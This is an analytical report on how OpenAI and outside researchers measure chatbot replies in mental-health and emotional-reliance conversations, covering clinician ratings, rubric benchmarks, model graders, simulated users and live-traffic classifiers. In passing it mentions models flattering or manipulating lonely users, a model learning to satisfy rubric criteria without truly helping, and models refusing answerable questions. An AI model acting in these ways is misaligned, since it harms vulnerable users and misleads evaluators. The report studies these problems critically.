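OpenAI recruits its clinicians through the Global Physician Network, a pool of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practiced in 60 countries. By early September 2025, more than 90 physicians from 30 countries had helped, including psychiatrists and pediatricians, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *OpenAI’s mental health roadmap*. The clinicians who had helped by late October were psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners. The network is separate from the expert council, which advises the company.

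The clinicians did four kinds of work. Some wrote ideal replies to prompts about mental health, which a developer can use in supervised fine-tuning or give to a grader as a standard of comparison. Some analyzed replies that models had given. These analyses are probably the most useful for writing a rubric, because a clinician's explanation of what is wrong with a reply is already close to a criterion for catching the same fault. Some rated the safety of replies from different models, and a grader's scores can be checked against those ratings. Others gave general guidance, whose influence is the hardest to trace.

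OpenAI's count of "more than 170" includes anyone who did at least one of these things. It gave no breakdown, so the number who rated replies is unknown. OpenAI also did not explain how it turned an analysis or a rating into a line of a taxonomy, or who decided when two clinicians wanted different lines. It said it had worked with the network to produce targeted tests for internal use, similar to its earlier work on HealthBench. Those tests remain private, but HealthBench is public, so readers can see what criteria written by physicians look like.

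### How HealthBench turns criteria into a score

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, tests how well language models handle health questions. OpenAI produced its 5,000 conversations partly by synthetic generation and partly by having people try to make models fail. It chose difficult conversations, which run over several turns, in many languages, with laypeople and health workers as users. The model being tested must write the best possible reply to the user's last message. OpenAI worked with 262 physicians, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*.

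Physicians wrote a separate rubric for each conversation. A criterion may, for example, require a particular fact or discourage technical jargon (HTN, *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems*, 2025). The rubrics contain 48,562 criteria, or about ten per conversation. According to *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025), each criterion has a point value, positive for something the reply should do and negative for something it should not, and the grader records only whether the reply met the criterion.

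A reply's score is the sum of the points for the criteria it met, divided by the total of the positive points, which is the most it could have earned. Suppose a user writes that they have stopped seeing friends because they prefer the chatbot's company. The criteria and reply in this example are invented.

| Invented criterion | Points | Met? | Points counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encourages the user to contact a particular friend or relative | +7 | Yes | 7 |
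| Acknowledges the user's loneliness without alarm or mockery | +5 | Yes | 5 |
| Asks whether sleep, work or study has suffered | +3 | No | 0 |
| Claims to miss the user between conversations | −6 | Yes | −6 |

The reply earns 7 + 5 − 6 = 6 points out of a possible 15, a score of 0.40. If the grader overlooked the reply's claim to miss the user, the score would double to 12 out of 15, or 0.80.

Physicians' opinions affect this score through both the choice of criteria and the points assigned to them. The points also determine how much good behavior can offset bad behavior. A reply that met all three positive criteria but made the manipulative claim of missing the user would score 9 out of 15, or 0.60. This is higher than the 7 out of 15, or 0.47, for a reply that only encouraged the user to call a friend. OpenAI's main metric for sensitive conversations, not_unsafe, does not allow such offsets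 because OpenAI uses it to check that a reply contains nothing the relevant policy disallows. But a pass-or-fail metric gives a merely harmless reply the same result as a very good one, while a rubric can score them differently.

OpenAI used GPT-4.1, one of its own language models, as the grader. The model only has to check whether a reply did specific things, which is easier than judging whether the reply is good medicine. OpenAI compared GPT-4.1's judgments with physicians' and found that the two agreed about as often as physicians agreed with one another. That is a reasonable standard for a grader, though not a high one where physicians often disagree. The comparison also provides little evidence about mental health, which is the subject of only about an eighth of the conversations.

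Some criteria suit this method better than others. It is easy to check whether a reply gave a crisis number, but deciding whether it acknowledged someone's loneliness "without alarm" requires judgment, and two careful readers may disagree. A physician can often replace a vague criterion with several exact ones, but a model may then learn to satisfy each of them with a reply that a lonely person would not want to read.

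### MentalHealthBench

On 23 September 2026 OpenAI published a similar test for mental health alone, developed with more than 80 licensed experts. *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) says that most earlier evaluations concentrated on emergencies and measured success by broad criteria fixed in advance. They left out much of what people discuss with a chatbot, such as a difficult relationship, everyday stress or a friend in trouble. A good reply on these subjects needs practical judgment and respect for the user's right to decide. A test that only checks for forbidden content would pass almost any polite reply, even one that lacked these qualities.

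DoNews' *OpenAI发布心理健康对话基准MentalHealthBench* (2026), a news item labeled as generated by a language model, reports that the benchmark contains 5,262 weighted criteria and 1,215 synthetic conversations, which are in 19 languages and range from ordinary worries to emergencies. It also reports that the experts came from 22 countries and that the users fall into four groups, including teenagers, adults and caregivers. The benchmark averages a little over four criteria per conversation, less than half as many as HealthBench. With fewer criteria, each one counts for more of a conversation's score, so a grader's mistake would tend to change that score more.

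OpenAI calls MentalHealthBench an open benchmark, and its openness may matter more than its size. Clinicians outside the company can read the criteria and object to them, which they cannot do with the taxonomies. However, any developer can also train a model on a public test, deliberately or by accident. The benchmark's synthetic conversations may be tidier than what distressed people type, but using them avoids exposing real users' conversations.

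OpenAI soon made MentalHealthBench part of its routine testing. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a system card dated 7 October, has a section on the benchmark beside the one on simulated users. So does *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra and followed on 26 October.

### The clinicians' comparison of GPT-5 with GPT-4o

A year earlier, OpenAI had also asked clinicians to judge finished models. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies in difficult conversations and compared the version of GPT-5 released on 3 October 2025 with GPT-4o.

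| Type of conversation | Fall in undesired replies, GPT-5 against GPT-4o | n |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 39% | 677 |
| Self-harm and suicide | 52% | 630 |
| Emotional reliance | 42% | 507 |

These are the only published figures on the October update based on human judgment of individual replies. OpenAI reported larger gains from its model graders, but against a different earlier model. For the clinicians' ratings, as for sycophancy in live traffic, OpenAI gave only the relative fall in failures and not the actual rates, so the newer model may still fail in a large share of hard cases.

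The samples are also too small for fine comparisons within the table. The three values of n add up to 1,814, so they most likely count the replies from both models together. Suppose that the reviewers saw about 250 replies from each model in the emotional reliance test and marked 40% of GPT-4o's as undesired, against 23% of GPT-5's. The fall would be about 42%, but its 95% confidence interval, the range of true values that fits the sample reasonably well, would run from roughly 24% to 56%. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole improvement, but it could easily explain the differences between 39%, 42% and 52%, so these figures don't show that OpenAI made more progress on suicide than on delusions.

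OpenAI did not say that the comparison was blind. Even with the names removed, a clinician who had used ChatGPT might have recognized GPT-4o by its writing style. A reviewer who knows which reply comes from the newer, supposedly safer model may unintentionally rate that reply more favorably.

A second, less obvious problem is that some of the clinicians who rated the replies may have earlier written ideal replies for the same project, since clinicians could take on more than one task. If OpenAI trained GPT-5 on their examples, they would have been grading a model that had learned to write somewhat like them. Using a panel that had not worked on the project before and could not know which model wrote each reply would have resolved both problems at little extra cost.

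### How often the experts agreed

OpenAI published its clinicians' inter-rater agreement, a figure many developers leave out. The clinicians agreed on whether a reply was desirable in 71% to 77% of cases. OpenAI called this "fair" reliability and acknowledged that experts sometimes disagree about the best reply.

Agreement of 74%, the middle of that range, sounds better than it is, because two people who judged at random would also agree quite often. Suppose that each expert approves 60% of replies. If their verdicts had nothing to do with each other, both would approve a given reply 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time and both would reject it 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time. They would agree in 52% of cases by luck alone. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible beyond chance:

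kappa = (0.74 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.46

In this example, the experts' agreement beyond chance was a little under half of the maximum possible. The result depends heavily on the share of replies they approve, which OpenAI did not publish.

| Share of replies each expert approves | Agreement by chance | Kappa at 71% agreement | Kappa at 74% | Kappa at 77% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
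| 60% | 52% | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| 70% | 58% | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| 80% | 68% | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.28 |

If the experts approved 80% of the replies, 71% agreement would be barely better than chance. OpenAI chose conversations likely to draw out bad replies, so an approval rate that high is perhaps unlikely, at least for GPT-4o. On one widely used scale for kappa, "fair" means 0.21 to 0.40. If OpenAI used the word in that sense, its experts' kappa was lower than the 0.46 in the example.

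*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and several other universities, reports that a model grader matched the majority verdict of human experts in 83.3% of the cases reviewed, with a kappa of 0.667. The two figures are consistent if chance agreement was about 50%. Agreement with a group of experts is usually easier to reach than agreement between two individuals, because a majority vote cancels some of the individuals' mistakes. The figures therefore don't show that the grader understood the conversations better than OpenAI's clinicians did.

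### What disagreement means for a grader

OpenAI has not said whether it trained or tuned its graders on the clinicians' ratings. If it did, or if it checked the graders against those ratings, disagreement among the clinicians limits how well the graders could perform.

In the simplest case, every reply has a right verdict that experts sometimes miss. If each expert is right 85% of the time and their mistakes are independent, two experts will both be right or both be wrong, and so agree, in 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of cases. That is close to the figure OpenAI reported. A flawless grader would match any single expert only 85% of the time, so a developer who treated that expert's verdicts as correct would count the other 15% as the grader's errors. Using the majority verdict of three such experts would raise accuracy from 85% to about 94%.

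Random mistakes of this sort would also have made GPT-5's improvement look smaller than it was. Suppose that 40% of GPT-4o's replies and 20% of GPT-5's were truly undesired, a fall of one half. Experts who are wrong 15% of the time would mark some good replies as undesired and miss some bad ones, giving rates of about 43% and 29%, a fall of only about a third. If the experts favored the newer model, however, the published figures could overstate the improvement.

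But much of the disagreement probably reflects differences in clinical opinion rather than error. Psychologists trained in different schools may disagree about how soon to challenge a false belief, or whether a chatbot should tell a lonely person to seek company. Collecting more votes would show only which view is more common in the pool, not which is right. A grader trained on those votes would apply the more common view to everyone, without the caution that the split might warrant. Reinforcement learning would then push the chatbot toward replies that many clinicians dislike.

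Written criteria handle disagreement among clinicians somewhat better than bare ratings do, because they expose it before grading starts. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for risky mental health conversations, goes further by having clinicians rate whole conversations independently and then agree on a consensus for each one. The researchers calibrated their model grader against that consensus. A panel of ten guided the project, including clinicians, researchers, two AI developers, and people who had been patients of human therapists and had used AI for support. This last group adds a perspective missing from OpenAI's network of professionals, since a reply that satisfies a psychiatrist may still seem dismissive to the person who receives it. A consensus can hide disagreement as easily as a vote can, particularly if the most senior person speaks first.

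### Checks of graders against clinicians

The largest direct comparison of model graders with human experts is in *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2026). It used 1,000 single-turn exchanges derived from counseling, each with one human reply and nine from language models. Four model graders (GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) scored every reply from 1 to 5 on seven qualities. Three human experts with psychiatric training scored the same replies without knowing who or what had written them. The dataset is called MentalAlign-70k because each grader gave 70,000 ratings.

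The researchers distinguished between ranking replies in the same order as the clinicians and giving them the same scores. If clinicians give three models average scores of 2, 3 and 4 and a grader gives them 3, 4 and 5, the order is identical but every score is a point too high. The researchers' measure of consistency would be a perfect 1, but their measure of absolute agreement would be 0.67. They also excluded any score that a grader gave to a model from its own family, in case the grader was biased toward that model.

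The graders systematically scored replies too high. They were reliable on guidance and informativeness, less precise on empathy, and partly unreliable on safety and relevance. Adding a point to every reply's score would do little harm in training, because reinforcement learning uses the differences between scores. Inflated scores matter more when a developer publishes the share of replies that pass, because they raise that share directly. The weakness on safety and empathy is more serious, because a wellbeing grader is meant to judge those qualities and errors on them can change which reply scores higher.

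The study probably overstates how reliable the graders would be as a reward signal. Badawi and colleagues averaged each model's scores over all the conversations before comparing graders with clinicians, so their reliability figures describe how well a grader ranks nine models. A reward signal scores one reply at a time, so errors in individual scores don't average out. The study may also understate how well graders work in current practice, because its graders used a general five-point scale instead of specific criteria like HealthBench's, and all four were models from 2025 or earlier.

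*HealthBench-Psych* (2026) shows what happens when the criteria are specific. HealthBench doesn't label conversations by medical specialty, so the researchers had a language model read what the user wrote in each of the 5,000 conversations and decide whether the main concern was psychiatric or related to mental health. Clinicians then checked the selection in two blind rounds. The researchers added conversations they already knew did not belong, to test the clinicians' attention. The final set had 610 conversations, 12.2% of the original.

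The researchers ran 20 models on this set and had three graders from different companies score the replies. The graders ranked the models almost identically, with a Kendall's tau of at least 0.92, which means that any two graders put at least about 96% of model pairs in the same order. The best models were statistically tied, so their order means little. Two models also scored lower because they refused to answer, which had nothing to do with clinical skill.

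With criteria this specific, a developer could apparently swap one company's grader for another's and get nearly the same ranking. That makes it less likely that a grader simply favors its own maker's models. The rankings could still be wrong, because three graders can make the same errors, as their shared tendency to score generously in MentalAlign-70k suggests. In the blind review for *HealthBench-Psych*, clinicians judged which conversations belonged in the set, not whether the graders had scored the replies correctly.

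## Automated tests for emotional reliance before release

Clinicians read more than 1,800 replies to compare GPT-5 with GPT-4o. That process is too slow for a company that changes ChatGPT's default model every few months, so OpenAI uses model graders for routine checks. In October 2025 it introduced two automated tests, one for emotional reliance and one for mental health. The mental health test covers delusions, psychosis and mania.

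### How the test works

OpenAI tests a candidate model on saved conversations of a kind that its earlier models handled badly. OpenAI said in November 2025 that these conversations are typically very long and include undesired replies from past models. The candidate model receives the whole conversation and writes only the next reply, which a grader checks against OpenAI's policy on unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. The not_unsafe score is the share of replies in which the grader finds nothing the policy disallows, so a score of 0.95 means that 5% of replies failed.

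In an invented example, a user has spent sixty messages describing a quarrel with her sister, and an older model has told her that it understands her better than her family does. She now writes that she will skip her sister's wedding and spend the evening chatting instead. The candidate model has to reply as though it had made the older model's remark. It should fail the test if it agrees that her family doesn't deserve her, and pass if it suggests going to the wedding for an hour. But it would probably also pass if it stiffly reminded her that an AI cannot replace human relationships, and she might still stay home after reading that.

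The score therefore doesn't measure whether a reply helped or how severe a failure was. Urging the user to cut off her sister and making a mildly possessive remark each count as one failure. The conversation also stops after one reply, so the test doesn't show how she would have responded. OpenAI adds in its 2026 cards that it tests the model without the wider product's safeguards, so a reply that fails the test might not reach a real user in the same form.

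OpenAI does not state how many conversations the emotional reliance test contains or give a margin of error for its scores. A neighboring test, on personal data, may have only 29 conversations, because all of its scores in the cards for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are 0.931, 0.966 or 1.000, which are 27, 28 and 29 out of 29. In a set of that size, a single reply would move the score by more than three percentage points. The emotional reliance scores don't fit a set that small.

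### The October 2025 results

OpenAI ran the new tests on the 15 August and 3 October 2025 versions of ChatGPT's default model. Each score is the share of replies to which the grader did not object. The score rose from 0.507 to 0.976 for emotional reliance and from 0.273 to 0.926 for mental health.

The August version of GPT-5 had been live for weeks before OpenAI had these tests. On 26 August, OpenAI wrote that GPT-5 had shown "meaningful improvements" in avoiding unhealthy emotional reliance. That may have been true compared with GPT-4o, for which the October card has no score, but the August version still failed about half of the hard cases when OpenAI later tested it.

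The October gain is large partly because of how OpenAI chose the test cases. It built the tests around conversations in which its existing models "were not yet giving ideal responses", and it warned that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. A model scores badly almost by definition on cases chosen because it or a closely related model failed them, so a newer model can score much better without being much better overall.

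An example with invented numbers illustrates how large this effect can be. Suppose an old model responds once to each of 10,000 conversations. It has a 50% chance of failing in each of 1,000 conversations and a 2% chance in each of the other 9,000. It will fail in about 500 + 180 = 680 conversations, or 6.8%. The developer keeps those 680 conversations as a test.

| Invented example | Failure rate over all 10,000 | Score on the 680 kept conversations |
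|---|---|---|
| Old model, run again | 6.8% | 0.63 |
| New model that fails equally often, but in unrelated conversations | 6.8% | 0.93 |

The old model scores above zero on the second run because some of its first failures were due to chance. The new model scores 0.30 higher, even though its overall failure rate is the same, because nobody selected the conversations for its weaknesses. In practice a new version inherits many of the old one's faults, so the real distortion is probably smaller. OpenAI's clinicians also preferred GPT-5 to GPT-4o on different conversations and against a different baseline, so selection alone is unlikely to explain the October gain, although the jump from 0.507 to 0.976 is a poor guide to the size of that gain.

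If OpenAI trained the October version on conversations similar to those in the test, that could inflate the gain further. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the December card for GPT-5.2, states that two tests of prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in material the model reads) shared some data with training, and that a cybersecurity test did not. It does not state whether the emotional reliance test overlapped with training.

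OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), which covers voice models released in July 2026, gives better evidence on whether gains carry over. OpenAI tested the models on two sets of difficult prompts. It transcribed one set from recordings that users had agreed to share, and generated the other from its own safety policies and converted it to speech. On the synthetic prompts, the emotional reliance score rose from 0.72 for the previous voice model to 0.91 for GPT-Live-1. On the prompts from users, it fell from 0.88 to 0.82, a drop OpenAI called slight and not statistically significant.

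OpenAI's explanation is that real conversations are often more ambiguous, have longer histories, and include users who keep pushing for an unsafe answer. It concedes that success on the synthetic set "may not translate to production behavior". The new model had evidently improved on the cases OpenAI's policy describes, with no measurable benefit in the cases users brought. The October 2025 text test is closer to those real cases because OpenAI based it on real traffic, which is some reason to trust it more.

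### Two scores for the same August model

When OpenAI published its next card in November, the scores of the older versions had changed.

| Version of GPT-5 | Emotional reliance, October card | Emotional reliance, November card | Mental health, October card | Mental health, November card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 August | 0.507 | 0.688 | 0.273 | 0.251 |
| 3 October | 0.976 | 0.986 | 0.926 | 0.944 |

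The August version's score on emotional reliance rose 18 points, though OpenAI had announced no change to the model. OpenAI had warned in October that the new tests "may evolve over time", but in November it did not mention the difference. The difference could come from variation in the model's replies between runs, though this would rarely move a score so far unless the test set were very small. OpenAI could also have changed the policy, the grader or the conversations.

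OpenAI appears to have replaced the conversations in at least the personal data test between the two cards. In the October card, the August version scored 0.876 on that test, which is impossible with 29 conversations and one reply to each. Its score of 0.966 in the November card fits exactly. OpenAI may well have revised the emotional reliance conversations at the same time. With the November figures, the improvement in emotional reliance scores from August to October shrinks from 47 points to 30, but failures still fall by about 95%.

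### GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and the promise to block launches

The December card repeats the emotional reliance and mental health scores that OpenAI published with GPT-5.1 in November, so readers can reasonably read the two sets of results together.

| Model | Emotional reliance | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Instant, 15 August | 0.688 | 0.251 |
| GPT-5 Instant, 3 October | 0.986 | 0.944 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 0.945 | 0.883 |
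| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.938 | 0.995 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 0.812 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 0.785 | 0.684 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.955 | 0.915 |

OpenAI called both GPT-5.1 models' lower scores on its emotional reliance test a "slight regression". Instant's failure rate on that test roughly quadrupled, from 1.4% to 5.5%, and its failure rate on mental health roughly doubled, from 5.6% to 11.7%. The emotional reliance test uses deliberately hard cases, so four more failures per hundred could matter little in everyday use, though those cases are the ones OpenAI built the test to measure.

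Six months earlier, OpenAI had promised to treat personality faults as reasons to block a launch. It released GPT-5.1 anyway, reasoning that Instant still beat the August version on every test and that both new models were broadly comparable with their predecessors. OpenAI had replaced the August version almost six weeks before this release because it handled distressed users poorly, so it was an easy standard to beat. The company said it was investigating emotional reliance further and would keep measuring live conversations, which could lead it to send some of them to safer models.

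The promise allowed for some drop in scores, as any sensible rule would, because these scores vary so much by themselves. But OpenAI refers to "safety launch requirements" in the December card and a "safety bar" in later ones without giving a numerical threshold for either. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether GPT-5.1 met the threshold easily or OpenAI made an exception.

GPT-5.2 followed on 11 December. In Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025), Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, denied that the company had rushed the release and said it was improving on "pretty much every dimension of safety", including emotional reliance. The reasoning model did improve on emotional reliance, recovering from 0.785 to 0.955, but the Instant model slipped from 0.945 to 0.938. That drop is probably not meaningful, but it isn't an improvement, and the new Instant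 model failed more than four times as often as the October version. OpenAI's summary in the card made the same general claim as Simo.

In September 2025, OpenAI decided to transfer some sensitive conversations to models that reason before answering. This made sense at the time, because GPT-5 Thinking scored higher in the table than the August version of Instant on both tests. After the October update, Instant scored far higher than GPT-5 Thinking, with 0.944 against 0.466 on mental health. If these tests reflect how the models behave in real conversations, transferring a delusional user to GPT-5 Thinking after that update would have made a bad reply more likely.

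These tests depend on graders that make mistakes, and the GPT-5.2 card gives two examples from other tests. Some apparent failures on jailbreaks came from "grader issues". On a self-harm test with images, staff read the failed replies, found that the grader had wrongly rejected some, and concluded that the model met the requirements for launch. They were right to check, but reading only the failures can raise a score but not lower it, since any harmful reply that the grader passed still counts as a pass.

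### From saved conversations to simulated users

By early 2026, some scores on the saved conversations were so close to 1 that the tests could no longer show much progress. OpenAI changed the format of its emotional reliance and mental health tests with the *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026), published in March, and added a self-harm test in the new format. In these tests, a language model plays a user who talks with the candidate model over many turns, reacting to its replies and trying to draw out bad ones.

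This makes the test less artificial, because the candidate no longer has to continue from another model's mistakes. If a conversation goes wrong, the candidate's own replies led it there. A model that discourages dependence early may never reach the dangerous part of a conversation, while one that flatters a little in each message can gradually steer it toward harm, as seems to have happened in many of the real cases of 2025. But a simulated user has no family to neglect or job to lose, and may be easier to persuade than a lonely person.

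The meaning of the score also changed, because the grader now judges every message from the candidate instead of only the final reply. The not_unsafe score is now the share of messages without a breach, so it can be high even when many conversations contain one. If a conversation has 20 replies and breaches occur independently, a score of 0.995 means that about one conversation in ten contains a breach, and a score of 0.963 means that more than half do. Breaches probably cluster in the worst conversations, which would lower both proportions, but OpenAI does not publish the length of the conversations or the share that contain a breach.

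The emotional reliance scores from the new test are below. Only scores in the same column are comparable.

| Model | March 2026 card | May 2026 card | August 2026 card |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 0.945 | 0.976 | |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.952 | 0.992 | |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 0.992 | 0.995 | 0.987 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | | 0.963 | 0.965 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | | | 0.989 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | | | 0.961 |

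Failure rates from different cards can't be compared directly. GPT-5.2 Instant's rate dropped from 4.8% in the March card to 0.8% in the May card, although it was nominally the same model. OpenAI says it tests the latest versions of older models and that results vary somewhat. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for its August update, states more directly that policies, graders and datasets change over time and that scores from earlier cards "should generally not be considered directly comparable".

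The 2025 and 2026 results are even harder to compare. GPT-5.1 Instant scored 0.945 both on the saved conversations and in the March simulations, but the first figure counts final replies and the second counts all messages. The October 2025 version of GPT-5, which had the best emotional reliance score of any model on the old test, does not appear in the simulated-user results of March, May or August. Those later models therefore can't be compared directly with the one that OpenAI presented as its great improvement. OpenAI could have made that comparison possible with little effort by running the October version through the new test.

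### Releases after lower scores in 2026

GPT-5.3 Instant did well on emotional reliance but scored lower than GPT-5.2 Instant on self-harm, with 0.911 compared to 0.920 with simulated users and 0.895 compared to 0.923 on saved conversations. OpenAI acknowledged the regression and released the model in March.

In May, the score for emotional reliance declined. GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.963 against 0.995 for GPT-5.3 Instant, so the share of messages with a breach rose about sevenfold, from 0.5% to 3.7%. OpenAI reported that the difference was not statistically significant and described the two models as largely comparable. It used an exact McNemar test, which considers only cases where one model passes and the other fails, for the saved conversations, but did not name a test for the simulations.

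The sevenfold increase was not significant, but that is as much a sign of a weak test as of a harmless change. If messages were independent, about 150 from each model would have been enough to make the difference significant. Messages in the same conversation are not independent, so more may have been needed, but the test evidently cannot reliably detect changes of a size that OpenAI should want to know about. In the August card, GPT-5.5 Instant again scored below GPT-5.3 Instant, at 0.965 compared with 0.987. Two results in the same direction make chance a less likely explanation, although the tests may have shared much of their material. The May and June updates raised the score to 0.988 and 0.989.

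In August, GPT-5.6 Sol and a smaller model called Luna replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT. Sol scored 0.961, which erased that gain, and Luna scored 0.965. OpenAI called Sol largely comparable with the June update except on self-harm, where the score fell from 0.967 to 0.901. This time OpenAI itself called the regression statistically significant, on the same day it released the model.

OpenAI gave much the same reason on all three occasions, that it had not seen more undesirable replies in online experiments before release. It said it would keep monitoring and look into why the two kinds of test disagreed. In May 2025 it had promised something close to the opposite, that other evidence could block a launch even when A/B tests looked good. The comparison is imperfect because the A/B tests behind the sycophantic update measured what users liked, while those of 2026 looked for harmful replies.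 Still, when OpenAI released GPT-5.1, it explained that such replies are so rare, and A/B tests so small, that the results have wide error bars. Finding no increase in such tests is therefore weak reassurance about a model that has just done significantly worse on a test designed to be sensitive.

### Tests for teenagers and the GPT-6 cards

The August card also contained OpenAI's first separate tests for users under 18, for whom its policy on emotional reliance is stricter. The tests cover six subjects and use difficult examples derived from real traffic. OpenAI also said it trains the model with additional safety data for teenagers, partly to prevent romantic roleplay.

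GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.921 on emotional reliance, while the three versions of GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.927, 0.944 and 0.937. Emotional reliance was the only one of the six subjects on which Sol scored lower than all three. OpenAI found no statistically significant differences, and the gap may well be due to chance. But Sol's clearest gains were on eating disorders and on age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges, so the extra training seems to have helped less with emotional reliance than with subjects where the forbidden content is easier to define.

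In September OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in all three tests with simulated users and on all six subjects for teenagers. It also renamed the not_unsafe metric. For saved conversations it became the "safe completion rate", and for simulated users it became "safe", still defined as the share of messages that break no policy. The old name was clumsy but more accurate, because failing to detect a breach does not show that a reply is safe for the person reading it.

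OpenAI kept the simulated users and the under-18 tests in its card for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 7 October. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November, less than eleven weeks after the Astra card. At that pace, OpenAI may replace a model before anyone can tell whether a small drop in its score was real, as it did with the first version of GPT-5.5 Instant.

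## Measuring live conversations, and why the reported gains differ

Tests built from hard cases can show which model handles them better, but not how often such cases come up. To find that out, a developer has to examine real conversations. OpenAI does this with classifiers, language models that read a conversation and answer a fixed question about it, such as whether the user is seeking emotional support.

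### The classifiers in the OpenAI and MIT study

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published an early version of this method in March 2025, a month before the sycophancy episode. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) built 25 classifiers. Five check a whole conversation for broad themes: loneliness, vulnerability, self-esteem, problematic use and possible dependence. The other twenty detect specific cues. Twelve cover the user's messages (for example, whether the user prefers the chatbot to people), six cover the chatbot's messages (for example, whether it uses a pet name or claims to be sentient), and two cover an exchange between them (for example, whether either accepts a title such as "girlfriend").

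A narrow classifier runs only if a related broad one flags the conversation. This saves a lot of computing because most conversations have little emotional content, but any that the broad classifiers miss never reach the narrow ones.

In the study's month-long trial, a conversation counted as positive if a single message in it did, which creates a bias in long conversations. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one message in 200. It will flag about 5% of ten-message conversations that contain no real cue, but 63% of those with 200 messages. Phang and colleagues worked out a correction. If a conversation has N messages and the classifier flagged m of them, the corrected score is the chance that a random draw of K messages would include at least one flagged message:

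corrected score = 1 − C(N − m, K) / C(N, K)

Here C(N, K) is the number of ways to choose K messages from N. With one flag in 200 messages and K set to 10, the score drops from 1 to 0.05. The correction lowered the heaviest users' scores somewhat but did not change the overall pattern. The researchers reported uncorrected scores in their main results.

To study ordinary ChatGPT use, the researchers ran about 36 million classifications on more than 3 million conversations, without any person reading them. They concentrated on heavy users of Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud. They labelled anyone who ranked among its top 1,000 users on any day a "power user" and followed that person for the rest of the study. Among roughly 6,000 power users who mostly used English, most triggered most classifiers in fewer than 1% of their conversations. The top tenth triggered them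 regularly, and a few people did so in more than half of their conversations. Most users' rates stayed level or fell over time, while a small group's rose.

The classifiers seem to detect real differences between users. About 400 of the users had also answered a survey, and those who considered ChatGPT a friend triggered the classifiers more often. But the researchers had checked each classifier against only a small set of internal examples, and they advised treating the results as descriptive statistics rather than precise judgments of individual conversations.

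In the trial, the link between heavy use and worse outcomes was fairly weak. The correlation between time spent and change in socializing was −0.217, so usage accounted for about 5% of the variation. The researchers assigned some participants a chatbot with an emotionally expressive voice and others one with a formal voice. The expressive chatbot gave more emotional cues, but its users did not clearly give more. The four-week trial may have been too short for such an effect to appear, and it had no comparison group without a chatbot.

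The concentration among a few users is the most important finding for measuring harm. An average over all users can look good while a small group does badly, and a random sample of traffic will include very few people from that group.

### Estimating how many users are attached

In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates for ChatGPT as a whole.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
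|---|---|---|
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |
| Suicidal thoughts, planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Emergency involving psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people and 0.07% is about 560,000. The groups overlap, so adding the rows would count some people twice. For suicide, the share of users covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

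OpenAI warned that small differences in method can change such figures a great deal. The reason is the base rate, meaning how common the condition is. Suppose that 1,500 of a million users are attached, the same 0.15%, and that a classifier has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. It finds 90% of the attached users and wrongly flags 1% of everybody else.

| Invented example | Users | Flagged |
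|---|---|---|
| Attached | 1,500 | 1,350 |
| Not attached | 998,500 | 9,985 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 11,335 |

Only 12% of the flags are right, although the classifier is correct about nearly 99% of users. A developer who simply counted flags would report that 1.1% of users were attached, more than seven times the true share. If the developer knows the classifier's error rates, it can correct the count:

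true share = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

In the example, this gives (0.011335 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01) = 0.0015, or 0.15%, which is the right answer. But the correction is sensitive to small errors in the assumed false-positive rate. If the developer assumes 0.9% instead of 1%, the estimate rises to 0.26%, and if it assumes 1.1%, the estimate falls to 0.04%, about a seventh as much.

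A second classifier could recheck the flags. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, it would keep 1,215 of the attached users and only about 100 of the others, so 92% of the remaining flags would be correct. But two language models are unlikely to make independent mistakes. For example, both might wrongly flag a novelist drafting love scenes with ChatGPT.

OpenAI acknowledged this trade-off in a footnote, saying that it accepts some false positives to get useful recall. It didn't publish its classifiers' recall or false-positive rates, give a range around the 0.15%, or say whether it had corrected the figure for false positives. The estimate is probably best read as roughly a million people, and even that depends on how OpenAI distinguishes attachment from affection.

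### Three measures of the October update

OpenAI also reported how much its 3 October update reduced undesired replies. The results from automated tests, live traffic and clinicians differ widely.

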